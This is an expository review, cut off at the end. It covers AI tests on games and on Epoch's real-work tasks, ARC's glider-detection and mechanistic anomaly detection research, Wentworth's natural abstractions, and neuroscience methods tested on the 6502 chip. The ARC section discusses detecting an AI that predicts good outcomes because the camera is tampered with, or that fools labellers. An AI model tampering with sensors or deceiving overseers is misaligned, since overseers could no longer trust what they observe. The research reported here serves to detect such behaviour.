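ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra played. The model wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation. In one game it recorded the level, the direction a hub faced, and the lengths of the mechanisms. These notes resemble the Apperception Engine's theories, although nobody designed the model to produce them in that form. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the result but pointed out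 that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

ARC-AGI-3 scores how well an agent plays, not what it writes down about the rules. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be very hard without a mostly accurate model of the rules that matter for winning. It could still be wrong about a rule it never needed, just as the Apperception Engine could predict an empty row without identifying which of 16 rules had produced it.

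### The same models on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would use for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 the month before.

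In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still fell short, with none of the six tested meeting the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

These results are compatible with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 partly because Epoch set a high standard for passing. A model can meet most of the requirements on every task and still fail every task. Hong and colleagues say that each piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. Some of the work passed under a lower standard, with two Claude models reaching the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

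Mistakes and successes are also easier to recognise in a game than they usually are in research. If an agent misunderstands a game, its moves soon stop having the effects it expects, and it can try something else. When it reaches the goal, the level ends. In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing in the data contradicted this, and the agent would have had to suspect its own set-up to notice the error. An agent that analysed recordings from a brain or an economy could make the same kind of mistake.

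Some of Epoch's requirements also depend on judgement about what a reader needs. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being shown many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one. Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, as Marcus had predicted when GPT-6 Astra came out. Mowshowitz similarly says that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

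Epoch's test is small and reflects one organisation's standards. Before publishing the October results, Epoch also removed at least one task, basic chart-making, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, it is less surprising that no model passed any of the remaining ones.

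## Finding hidden objects in a simulated world: gliders and natural abstractions

People found the glider by watching the Game of Life. Researchers in two programmes are trying to find such objects automatically. The Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems safe, starts from something people have noticed in their observations and looks for the object responsible for it. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wants an algorithm that finds every useful high-level description of a system. Most of this work is arguments and proofs, with few experiments.

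### Two sensors and a hidden glider

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2022) presents a thought experiment in which scientists observe the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At each step, a sensor fires if its cell is live. The scientists cannot see the rest of the grid and do not know the rules.

They notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A. In Christiano's made-up figures, each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if the sensors were independent, this "A-B pattern" would occur on 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001% of steps. It occurs on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often.

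A glider moves one cell every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to get from A to B. The scientists suspect that something travels between the sensors, and they call it a glider, but they don't know that it consists of five live cells.

They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings from random numbers. In the story, the model fills a large grid at random with 10% live cells, runs the Game of Life for 1,000 steps and reads off the two sensor cells. The scientists can inspect every calculation in the model but don't know what the calculations represent. Since the model reproduces the A-B patterns, the reason for them must be inside it.

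This assumes that the model simulates the world. A real network might not, just as the network trained on planetary orbits predicted them without using Newton's law. If the model had only memorised that B tends to fire 100 steps after A, it would contain no glider to find.

Christiano chose gliders as a simple stand-in for a problem with AI. Suppose an AI system predicts that a camera will show people who are safe and happy. It might predict this because it expects them to be safe, or because it expects someone to tamper with the camera. The Center wants a way to tell these cases apart, even though the camera would show the same picture in both.

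### A heuristic argument for the pattern

A heuristic argument is similar to a proof but produces an estimate. The estimate is based on the assumption that events are independent, and it changes when someone identifies a reason they are not.

The simplest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent at every step. At the start, 10% are live. Under the Game of Life's rule, the share of live cells at step 1 is

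0.9 × P(3 live neighbours) + 0.1 × P(2 or 3 live neighbours) ≈ 0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.182 ≈ 0.048

The Center rounds this to 5%. The method is exact for this step because the starting cells are independent. Repeating it gives about 0.75% at step 2, which is much too low because the live cells now come in clumps. After a few more steps, the method predicts that almost every cell is dead, but a real game leaves stable debris, known as ash.

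This argument also treats A and B as independent, so it can't explain the A-B patterns. The Center improves it by describing one way they could arise:

1. The random starting grid contains the five live cells of a glider. The Center puts the probability at about 0.004% per cell.
2. The glider meets only empty cells on its way.
3. If it is on the right diagonal, the rules of the game guarantee that it passes A and then passes B 100 steps later.

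The post does not derive the 0.004%, but a short calculation gives the same figure. Five particular cells are all live with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.001%. A glider heading in a given direction can start in any of four phases, so the total is 4 × 0.001% = 0.004%. The simple argument implies that the grid soon empties, which makes the second step likely, so the Center takes 0.004% as the predicted rate of A-B patterns. This is 40 times the rate for independent sensors but less than half the observed 0.01%.

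The estimate is rough. The Center notes that gliders can also form later, which would raise the rate, and that ash gets in their way, which would lower it. The 0.004% also ignores the cells around the glider's five live cells. The other 20 cells in the 5 × 5 block centred on the glider are all empty only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). But because each glider has five live cells, gliders at 0.004% of positions would make a sensor fire on about 0.02% of steps. Both corrections together give about 0.0024%, still well above the rate for independent sensors.

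### Turning the explanation into a detector

To decide whether a glider caused a new A-B pattern, a program checks the argument's premises against the model's grid. The five cells of a glider must have appeared in the right place, and the cells in its path must have been empty. If both conditions hold, the program attributes the pattern to a glider. Otherwise, the pattern was a coincidence or had another cause.

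The scientists could probably read this explanation and recognise the glider themselves. The program is meant for cases where they can't, such as a network with trillions of parameters. The premises in the glider example are easy to check because they are simple statements about cells. Other heuristic arguments may be harder to divide into premises, and the Center did not know whether it would always be possible to say how far an argument accounts for a particular case.

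### Coincidences, imitations and glider guns

A more thorough argument would list several causes of A-B patterns. The Center's example lists gliders at 0.004%, coincidences at 0.0001%, and "acorns" at 0.000001%. Christiano was not sure that an acorn, a small pattern that grows for a long time, could produce an A-B pattern. A detector that accepted any cause on the list would mistake coincidences and acorns for gliders.

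Coincidences are the easiest to exclude. They occur at the rate expected if A and B were independent, so they contribute nothing to the correlation between A and B. The scientists can therefore ask for an explanation of the correlation rather than of every A-B pattern.

That still leaves acorns and deliberate imitations. If the sensors were made of cells, someone could build a machine in the Game of Life that made them fire as though a glider had passed. The Center's solution, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection, relies on these causes being rare. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation in the training data and acorns explain the rest. For each new A-B pattern, the program searches for an argument that explains at least 99.9% of the training correlation without covering the new case. If it finds one, it flags the case as possibly not a glider. It always flags an acorn,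 because the argument still explains 99.99% of the correlation without the part about acorns. An ordinary glider should pass, because an argument that left out gliders would explain almost none of the correlation.

The program has the opposite problem with a glider gun, a pattern that repeatedly emits gliders. These gliders are real, but they were not in the random starting grid, so the argument does not cover them and the program flags them. The scientists would have an anomaly detector instead of the glider detector they wanted. They could add examples of glider guns to the training data, but they might not have any reliably labelled examples, because guns might appear only in worlds with advanced AI systems that could also fool the labellers.

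The Center proposes looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. The gun and the glider both cause A and B to fire, but the glider comes later in the chain of events. The program would therefore consider only arguments that explain both the correlation in the training data and why A and B each fired in the new case. To explain the correlation, an argument should have to include the claim that a glider passing A without meeting debris goes on to reach B. To explain why B fired, it should have to establish that a glider did pass A and met no debris. An argument that does both also covers the new A-B pattern, wherever the glider came from.

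The Center listed the verdicts it would want in some difficult cases:

| What happened | Desired verdict |
|---|---|
| One glider passed A and a different glider passed B | Not a glider |
| A glider passed A and crashed, but the crash site produced a new glider that reached B | Not a glider |
| A glider began to break up after hitting debris, then hit more debris and recovered | Probably not a glider |
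| A glider gun produced the glider | Hopefully a glider |
| A machine cleared debris from the glider's path | Hopefully a glider |

These verdicts are speculation because no program existed to produce them. The Center was unsure whether the search for the latest common cause would work, partly because it is unclear what it means to explain a correlation in a single case.

Another problem could cause the program to flag every glider. Any new case has some detail that was rare in the training data, such as an unusual combination of live cells far from the sensors. An argument could cover only gliders that appear without this detail. It would explain nearly all of the training correlation but not the new case, so the program would flag an ordinary glider. The Center hoped to rule out such arguments because the detail doesn't help explain how the glider travels. It had ideas for doing this but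 had not worked out a method.

Explaining objects by their causes can also have surprising results. In an appendix about strawberries, the Center concludes that an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, although it hopes that a glider from a gun would count as a glider. The cases probably differ in what needs explaining. A single glider sets off both sensors, but a strawberry's colour and flavour come from different chemicals and occur together because of the plant's genes and ancestry. In a copy, they would occur together because of the copying machine instead.

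### What the Center has tested since

The Alignment Research Center does not appear to have built the glider detector. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of the Center's researchers, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. But the Center's aim has not changed. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its new executive director describes plans to find explanations for what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment.

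Meanwhile, the Alignment Research Center has worked on the estimates that heuristic arguments produce. Researchers would ordinarily find out how often a model produces A-B patterns by running it many times and counting them. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of outperforming this random sampling. The Center conjectures that for any type of network, some method that reasons from the network's weights can do at least as well as sampling. Such a method must not assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has.

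Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this by estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights over random inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, works through the network one layer at a time, much as the simple argument about the Game of Life calculated the share of live cells one step at a time. That argument went wrong because it tracked only averages and ignored the clumping of live cells. Cumulant propagation also tracks how pairs of units vary together, and can add corrections for groups of three, four or more.

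Wu and colleagues checked their estimates against the results of running about 17 billion random inputs through the networks. On networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of their method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight hidden layers, the method became worse than sampling once it included groups of four. In theory, wider layers would restore its advantage.

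The method did particularly well on rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, its error was less than 30% of the true probability. Such an event would usually not appear in that many random samples. This is useful for AI safety because a catastrophic failure might be too rare to show up in testing.

These results are experimental, but a network with random weights has not learned anything, so it contains nothing like a glider. Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a small network to imitate another one. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random networks. They list the average behaviour of cellular automata as a problem for future work.

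The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, according to its website. Dealing with trained networks will require a way to identify the structure they have learned. The Center's researcher writes that the organisation does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Gliders in the Game of Life would be a good example to try.

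### Wentworth's search for natural abstractions

Wentworth's project starts from the idea that most details of a system make no difference far away, rather than from a particular object. For example, the positions of individual molecules in a gas soon stop mattering to anything outside it, but its temperature continues to matter. Wentworth uses the term "natural abstraction" for a summary that keeps the information relevant far away. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that these summaries are usually small, that they match the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of minds learn them. If so, people would have a better chance of recognising the concepts inside an AI system.

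In 2021, Wentworth planned to test the natural abstraction hypothesis on simulated worlds. A program would take a detailed simulation and return its natural abstractions. He could then check whether they were small, whether people recognised them, and whether different neural networks trained on the same world learned them.

The program first had to identify which information travels far. This is difficult because it normally requires summing over every combination of states of the variables in between, and even 100 two-state variables have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

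The calculation is much easier in a linear system, where each variable is a weighted sum of others plus random noise. Suppose that one region contains two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, each with a variance of 1, and that a distant region is affected only by x₁ + 2x₂. The distant variables are

y₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂) + noise

y₂ = 3(x₁ + 2x₂) + noise

The covariances, which measure how much two variables rise and fall together, are:

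| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | 2 | 6 |

The second row is twice the first, so the table contains only one independent pattern. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, detects this and returns weights in the ratio 1:2, the same as in x₁ + 2x₂, which is the only number that affects the distant region.

*Computing Natural Abstractions* (Wentworth, 2021) applies this technique to a random network of 50,000 variables. Wentworth chose neighbourhoods that were far apart, each with about 110 variables, and counted the independent patterns in the covariances between them. This gave him a working demonstration for linear systems, and he hoped to extend it to more realistic ones.

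### Why the linear method failed on chaotic systems

A common way to analyse a complicated system is to treat it as linear within a small region, as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. Wentworth planned to combine many of these local approximations. The plan failed for chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the whole outcome.

Two simple rules illustrate the difficulty. One doubles a number at each step. The other doubles it and then drops the whole-number part, so that 1.6 becomes 0.6. Starting from 0.3 and 0.8, the rules give:

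| Start | Double | Double and drop the whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Near either starting number, both rules double small differences, so a local linear approximation cannot distinguish between them. But under the doubling rule, an analyst can always recover the starting number, whereas the other rule sends 0.3 and 0.8 to the same number after one step. To see this, the analyst has to compare numbers that are far apart.

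Wentworth's own explanation was that a chaotic system keeps returning close to its earlier states, but leaves any small region between returns. Studying the region can reveal how fast nearby states separate, but not which information survives in the long run. He offered this as an intuition and gave no proof or experiment on a chaotic system. One reader replied that he could have tried systems of intermediate difficulty, such as linear systems with feedback.

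### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth returned to theory and proved a result about which information can travel far. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), named after the whispering game, is about a chain of messages, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each message depends only on the one before. According to the theorem, any information about M₀ that survives in the long run must be passed on perfectly from some point onwards, at least in the limit.

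The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The mutual information between M₀ and the latest message can never increase along the chain, because no player can restore what an earlier player lost. It also can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Once it has done so, no more information is being lost. Wentworth shows that this requires a deterministic constraint between neighbouring messages:

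f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

Here f and g are functions that each extract a feature of a message, such as its length. The feature f(Mₙ) contains all the information Mₙ has about the original message.

Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and each player gets it wrong 10% of the time. The message is correct about 55% of the time after 10 players and about 51% after 20, which is hardly better than guessing. But if every player preserves the number of letters, the last player can still tell from the length which word was sent.

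In a physical system, the "players" can be layers of air between a toaster and a thermometer, or the same gas at successive moments. Collisions between molecules destroy most of the information about a gas in a sealed box, but its energy, volume and number of molecules, which physicists already use to describe it, stay the same. The theorem also suggested an easier way to find natural abstractions, because looking for constraints takes far less computation than summing over all the possible states in between.

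The constraint does not have to be exact at every step, as long as it keeps getting closer to exact. Wentworth gives the example of cutting two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a small random error, so no single string preserves the original length exactly. But the number of strings doubles each round, so the new errors increasingly cancel out in the average. If a single cut has a typical error of 1 millimetre, the variance of the average after many rounds is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which approaches 1 square millimetre. The average is therefore always at least as accurate as a single measurement of the original string with the same typical error.

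Critics thought the theorem proved less than it seemed to. One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics close to tautological. According to the commenter, it establishes only that uncertainty about M₀ eventually stops growing, and that an observer needs to keep only the probabilities they assign to M₀. It does not identify a useful quantity, such as temperature, in an unfamiliar system. Another critic objected that the theorem applies only to infinitely long chains. Wentworth later conceded that he was wrong to assume that deterministic constraints would generally produce small summaries.

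### What happened to the planned experiments

In September 2021, after six months of work, Wentworth believed he was close to having a program that could take a simulation and return its natural abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviews the project and describes its lack of major experimental tests after almost two years as a worrying sign.

The more recent work is also theoretical. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two observers with different concepts can translate between them. They define a natural latent as a quantity that meets two conditions for two parts of a system:

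- Once the quantity is known, neither part provides any further information about the other.
- Either part is enough to work out the quantity on its own.

Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas. An observer can estimate the temperature well from either part. Once the observer knows the temperature, measuring the molecules in one part gives almost no further information about those in the other.

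Suppose two observers make the same predictions about both parts, and each has a concept that fully accounts for the connection between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one observer's concept is a natural latent, it can always be worked out from the other's. They also prove that no other kind of concept has this guarantee.

These theorems hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately, so unlike the Telephone Theorem, they don't rely on infinite chains. In one example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two outcomes nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first outcome, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. One of these theorems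 then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first outcome.

Wentworth and Lorell calculated these figures from the formulas. They did not run an algorithm on a simulated world to see which natural latents it found. They also point out that some systems have no natural latents.

### One object or every useful summary

The Center's approach can be used only after someone notices a correlation, and it looks only for that correlation's cause. Wentworth's approach would search the whole system and might find objects that nobody had noticed. His abstractions, like the local causal states used on automata and climate data, depend on the information one part of a system gives about another.

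The Center's detector would be easier to grade on the Game of Life, because the simulator could record whether a glider was behind each A-B pattern, and researchers could count the detector's mistakes. A program that returned every natural abstraction would be harder to grade, because the existing catalogue of patterns may be incomplete.

The two approaches would also treat imitations differently. A machine that always made A and B fire exactly as a glider does would create the same statistical relationship between them, so a natural latent based only on the sensor readings could not distinguish the machine from a glider. The Center's approach is designed to distinguish them by using what happened inside the model.

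Gliders also show why the Telephone Theorem's focus on the long run is a limitation. Suppose debris stops a glider in 1% of the cells it enters. About 78% of gliders would travel the 25 cells from A to B, but only about one in 23,000 would travel 1,000 cells. In the limit, no gliders would get through, so they would count as lost information under the theorem, even though they are the best explanation of what the sensors detect.

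The conditions for a natural latent can hold at a distance of 25 cells, but a single firing would not meet them. In the Center's figures, B fires 100 steps after only one in ten of A's firings, so one firing at A is poor evidence of a glider. A longer record would be more informative, because a glider passing centrally over a sensor in otherwise empty space produces the readings 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and either sensor could detect that sequence on its own.

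## Neuroscience methods tested on a simulated microprocessor

A microprocessor is much more like a brain than the Game of Life is. It has thousands of parts, organised into modules that store, move and combine information, but its design is fully known.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari Video Game System. The Visual6502 project had removed the chip's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

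Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. They did not play the games, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the game-control hardware. The recordings therefore show the games starting up.

Jonas and Kording also described in advance what a satisfying explanation of the processor would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to switch other modules on or off. Registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds or compares them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. They wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead an analyst towards this hierarchy.

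An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections, applied to the chip's wiring diagram alone, found several "types" of transistor, including one that stores information and one that controls how three registers use a shared set of wires. These groups reflect real differences in how the chip uses its transistors, but all 3,510 transistors are physically the same type, and the groups do not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

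### Damaging one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. To imitate this damage, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game, and checked whether the game drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
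| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but this makes no difference to the argument.

The chip's transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, and none of them is specific to a game. An analyst who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that the 186 transistors in the second row included some for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders.

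Suppose a transistor belongs to a circuit that shifts the digits of a binary number one place to the left. Any game can use this circuit, but of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong uses it before drawing its first frame. When the transistor is stuck, Donkey Kong fails and the other two start normally, so the transistor looks specific to Donkey Kong. A fourth game that also shifts a number during start-up would fail too, and the transistor would no longer look specific to Donkey Kong, even though its function hasn't changed. The lesion shows which of the tested games depend on the circuit during start-up, but not what the circuit does.

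The 1,565 "harmless" transistors could include some that mattered only after the first frame. A failure also does not prove that the game needed the transistor to work, because a transistor that is stuck on can hold a shared wire at the wrong voltage, which might do more damage than removing the transistor.

The effect of a disturbance also depends on when it happens. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the same simulator to disturb transistors briefly and record which others changed within the next half clock cycle. Disturbing transistor 452 affected many others at one moment, but few or almost none at two earlier moments. Disturbing transistor 134 affected no others at the moment they tested it, although it is wired to some. A wiring diagram shows which influences are possible, but many are inactive at any given time.

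Naming a part after the symptom of its loss is an old mistake. *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind and reality?* describes a lecture in which the neuroscientist Charles Gross imagined people pulling a tube out of a radio, hearing a whine, and naming the tube "the whine center". Researchers can make the same mistake when they remove parts of a trained neural network. Jonas and Kording suggest running a program that repeats a single operation, so that a failure would point to the circuit for that operation. This is feasible on a chip, but an animal behaviour that uses only one kind of computation is very hard to find.

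### Measuring activity

For the other analyses, Jonas and Kording recorded the activity of the undamaged chip. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse that a neuron produces.

A tuning curve shows how a cell's activity varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line on a screen. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording plotted the number of spikes in the previous 100 time steps against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak at one brightness, as a brightness detector might have. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they displayed directly helped set the pixel's brightness. They suspect the curves reflected different stages of the game. If a game runs one piece of code while drawing a dark background and another while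 drawing bright characters, any transistor that is more active while one of them runs will appear tuned to brightness.

They next looked at correlations among 64 transistors in Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that the transistors switched independently. If so, shuffling the data would not have changed how often many of them switched on together, but it did. Weak correlations can add up across a large group. If each of n transistors switches on equally often and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number that switch on together is larger than for independent transistors by a factor of

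1 + (n − 1)ρ

With n = 64 and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15. Real neurons also show weak pairwise correlations and strong group effects, which researchers have often taken as a clue to how the neurons interact. But the chip produces similar statistics even though its parts interact much more simply, so the pattern is weak evidence of the mechanism behind it.

Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within regions of the chip, much as an electrode or a brain scanner combines the activity of many cells. As in brain recordings, each region had its own rhythms, and the strength of the signal fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists interpret such a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself at the boundary between order and disorder. That explanation is implausible for a chip whose designers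 fixed its circuits. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

### Looking for influences and hidden signals

To find out which regions influenced which, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality. This method infers an influence from X to Y if X's past improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. They applied it to the averages from five regions whose functions they knew. Some of the results were right and others were wrong:

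| Result | Known design |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits (records of conditions such as a zero result) | Correct |
| The registers influence the accumulator (the main register for arithmetic) | Correct |
| Two parts of the decoder influence each other in Donkey Kong | Wrong, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers in Pitfall | Wrong, it does |

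Even a perfect set of arrows between five regions would not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

The last method, dimensionality reduction, describes the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording used a version that finds only non-negative signals and set it to return six, because six gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. One of the six closely followed the processor's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third showed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it.

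This was the most successful of the activity analyses, since all three signals exist and matter to how the chip works. But they explain little about the computation, because every program uses the clock and the read-write signal. Comparing six signals with a list of 25 true ones also gives 150 chances to find a good match, and Jonas and Kording showed the clearest matches. Neuroscientists have no such list for a brain.

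### Whether a processor is a fair test

Jonas and Kording released a first version of the study in May 2016, and it attracted attention before it appeared in a journal. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that a workshop audience at MIT was split over it. Some listeners told Jonas they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier. According to the 2017 blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?*, The Economist's cover called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty". Jonas describes the aim more modestly in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, as highlighting some deficiencies in the understanding that current techniques produce.

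The most obvious objection is that brains differ from processors. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, and it executes instructions one at a time, in step with a clock. Brains evolved and do many things at once. Neurons are noisy, typically have far more inputs than a transistor, and can sometimes take over the work of damaged areas.

Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution in generalising from one system to the other. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor, no randomness and only a few thousand parts, and researchers can record or change any part. They also point out that brains, like the chip, have modules that change how they handle inputs, and that brain rhythms may act as clocks.

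This is a good reply to the objection that the methods failed because the chip is complex. It is less convincing for methods that rely on something a brain has and the chip lacks. Averaging over a region and describing it by the tuning of its cells both make more sense if neighbouring cells do similar things. Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves may be better suited to brains, which seem more modular, but add that this modularity may be an illusion, since careful studies have found very varied responses within single brain areas.

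The lesion results may also depend on the chip's lack of redundancy. Almost half of its transistors were individually essential to all three games, whereas most animals can lose a single neuron without obvious harm, though some neurons in the worm *C. elegans* are exceptions. If a test system must not violate a tool's assumptions, as Lindsay requires, the chip may be a fair test of some of these methods but not of others.

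Another objection is that three games starting up are a narrow set of behaviours. Neuroscientists normally choose tasks that separate one process from another, and Jonas and Kording could in principle have written programs to do the same. They used only the games because experimenters have no comparable control over an animal's brain, and because many neuroscientists want to study natural behaviour. They accurately describe the study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods. It shows what the methods return without carefully designed experiments, but not how much a skilled team could learn by combining them.

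Whether a method failed also depends on what counts as understanding. Granger causality missed a real influence of one part of the chip on another, which is an error by any standard. Dimensionality reduction found real signals and fell short only because Jonas and Kording wanted a hierarchy of modules, which the method was not designed to find. They set no numerical threshold for success. In response to this kind of problem, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that a successful explanation must represent a computation both faithfully and concisely. The complete wiring diagram would fail by that definition because it includes every connection instead of summarising them.

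Jonas and Kording thought better theories would have helped most, since an analyst who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them. They also recommended testing new methods on processors before using them on brains. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends a similar approach for tinnitus research. It also makes the strong claim that Jonas and Kording's study changed how researchers evaluate brain scans.

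### Later attempts with better methods

Wang and Kording used the chip again to test whether a neural network could learn to recognise causes. They trained a transformer to decide whether one transistor affected another, given only recordings of undisturbed activity. The training pairs came from half of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong, and the correct answers came from their disturbance experiments. They then tested the transformer on the other half of the chip, at times not used in training.

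In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs (0.8%) were cause and effect. Wang and Kording therefore used a score that is high only when a method finds the real causes with few false alarms (1 is perfect). The transformer averaged 0.48, compared with 0.13 for both Granger causality and simple correlation. It did about as well on Pitfall (0.44) and Space Invaders (0.49) without further training. On a more common score, which gives more credit for recognising unrelated pairs, correlation got 0.87 and the transformer 0.97. The easy cases hid most of the difference between the two methods, as they do when accuracy is measured per cell in the Game of Life.

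The transformer was trained on a large set of known causes from the same system, which no brain researcher has. When Wang and Kording trained it on one stretch of the recording instead of hundreds, its score fell to about 0.25. On simulated brain scans, a newly trained version did well on most tests but poorly on three whose dynamics differed from its training examples. Even on the chip, it produced a list of links between transistors, and someone would still have to work out that a group of those transistors formed an adder.

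*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures for checking a proposed explanation of a system, using ten simulated systems that include the 6502. The most reliable measures involve changing something in the explanation, making the matching change in the system, and comparing the results.

One of their small examples shows why observation is not enough. A quantity x determines two others:

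m = 2x + 1

y = 3x + 2

The formula y = 1.5m + 0.5 is a false explanation of y, because m does not produce y. When x is 2, m is 5 and y is 8, which matches the formula's result of 1.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 8. The formula gives the correct y for every value of x, so observation alone cannot show that the explanation is false. But if an experimenter sets m to 9 and leaves x at 2, y stays at 8, while the formula predicts 14. A transistor that seems tuned to brightness could likewise vary with brightness without helping to produce it.

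For the 6502, Méloux and colleagues compared simulations at the level of transistors, logic gates and whole instructions. In the faulty versions, the accumulator's highest binary digit, worth 128, was stuck at 0, so 200 would become 72. Their own measure, causal abstraction error, distinguished the correct explanations from the faulty ones on every system in the benchmark.

The processor part of this test was much easier than the original exercise. People supplied the explanations, and the comparison used only the numbers in the registers, so the test didn't require identifying which transistors made up a register. The measure can also be used to check whether the parts that an explanation ignores are irrelevant, but the processor test included no such parts.

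Méloux and colleagues suggest using their measure to guide an automated search for explanations. An AI agent could then attempt the original exercise, starting from the simulator and an unlabelled wiring diagram. A new chip with an unpublished design would be a better test than the 6502, because the 6502's design is public and a language model might recognise the chip and recite its documentation. NewtonBench alters the laws of physics for the same reason.

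## Interpretability methods tested on small networks with known answers

Engineers know how the 6502 works because they designed it. The computation inside a neural network comes from training rather than design. Training sets the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), and researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights do. To test interpretability methods, they need networks whose computation they already understand.

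Researchers can get a network with a known answer in three ways. They can translate a program directly into the network's weights, train the network while forcing it to follow a chosen design, or train it on a board game and use the position on the board as the answer. With translation, they know exactly how the network works, and with forced training they know approximately. With a game, they know the position on the board but not how the network works, because it might predict moves without using the board as a person would.

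### From a program to weights

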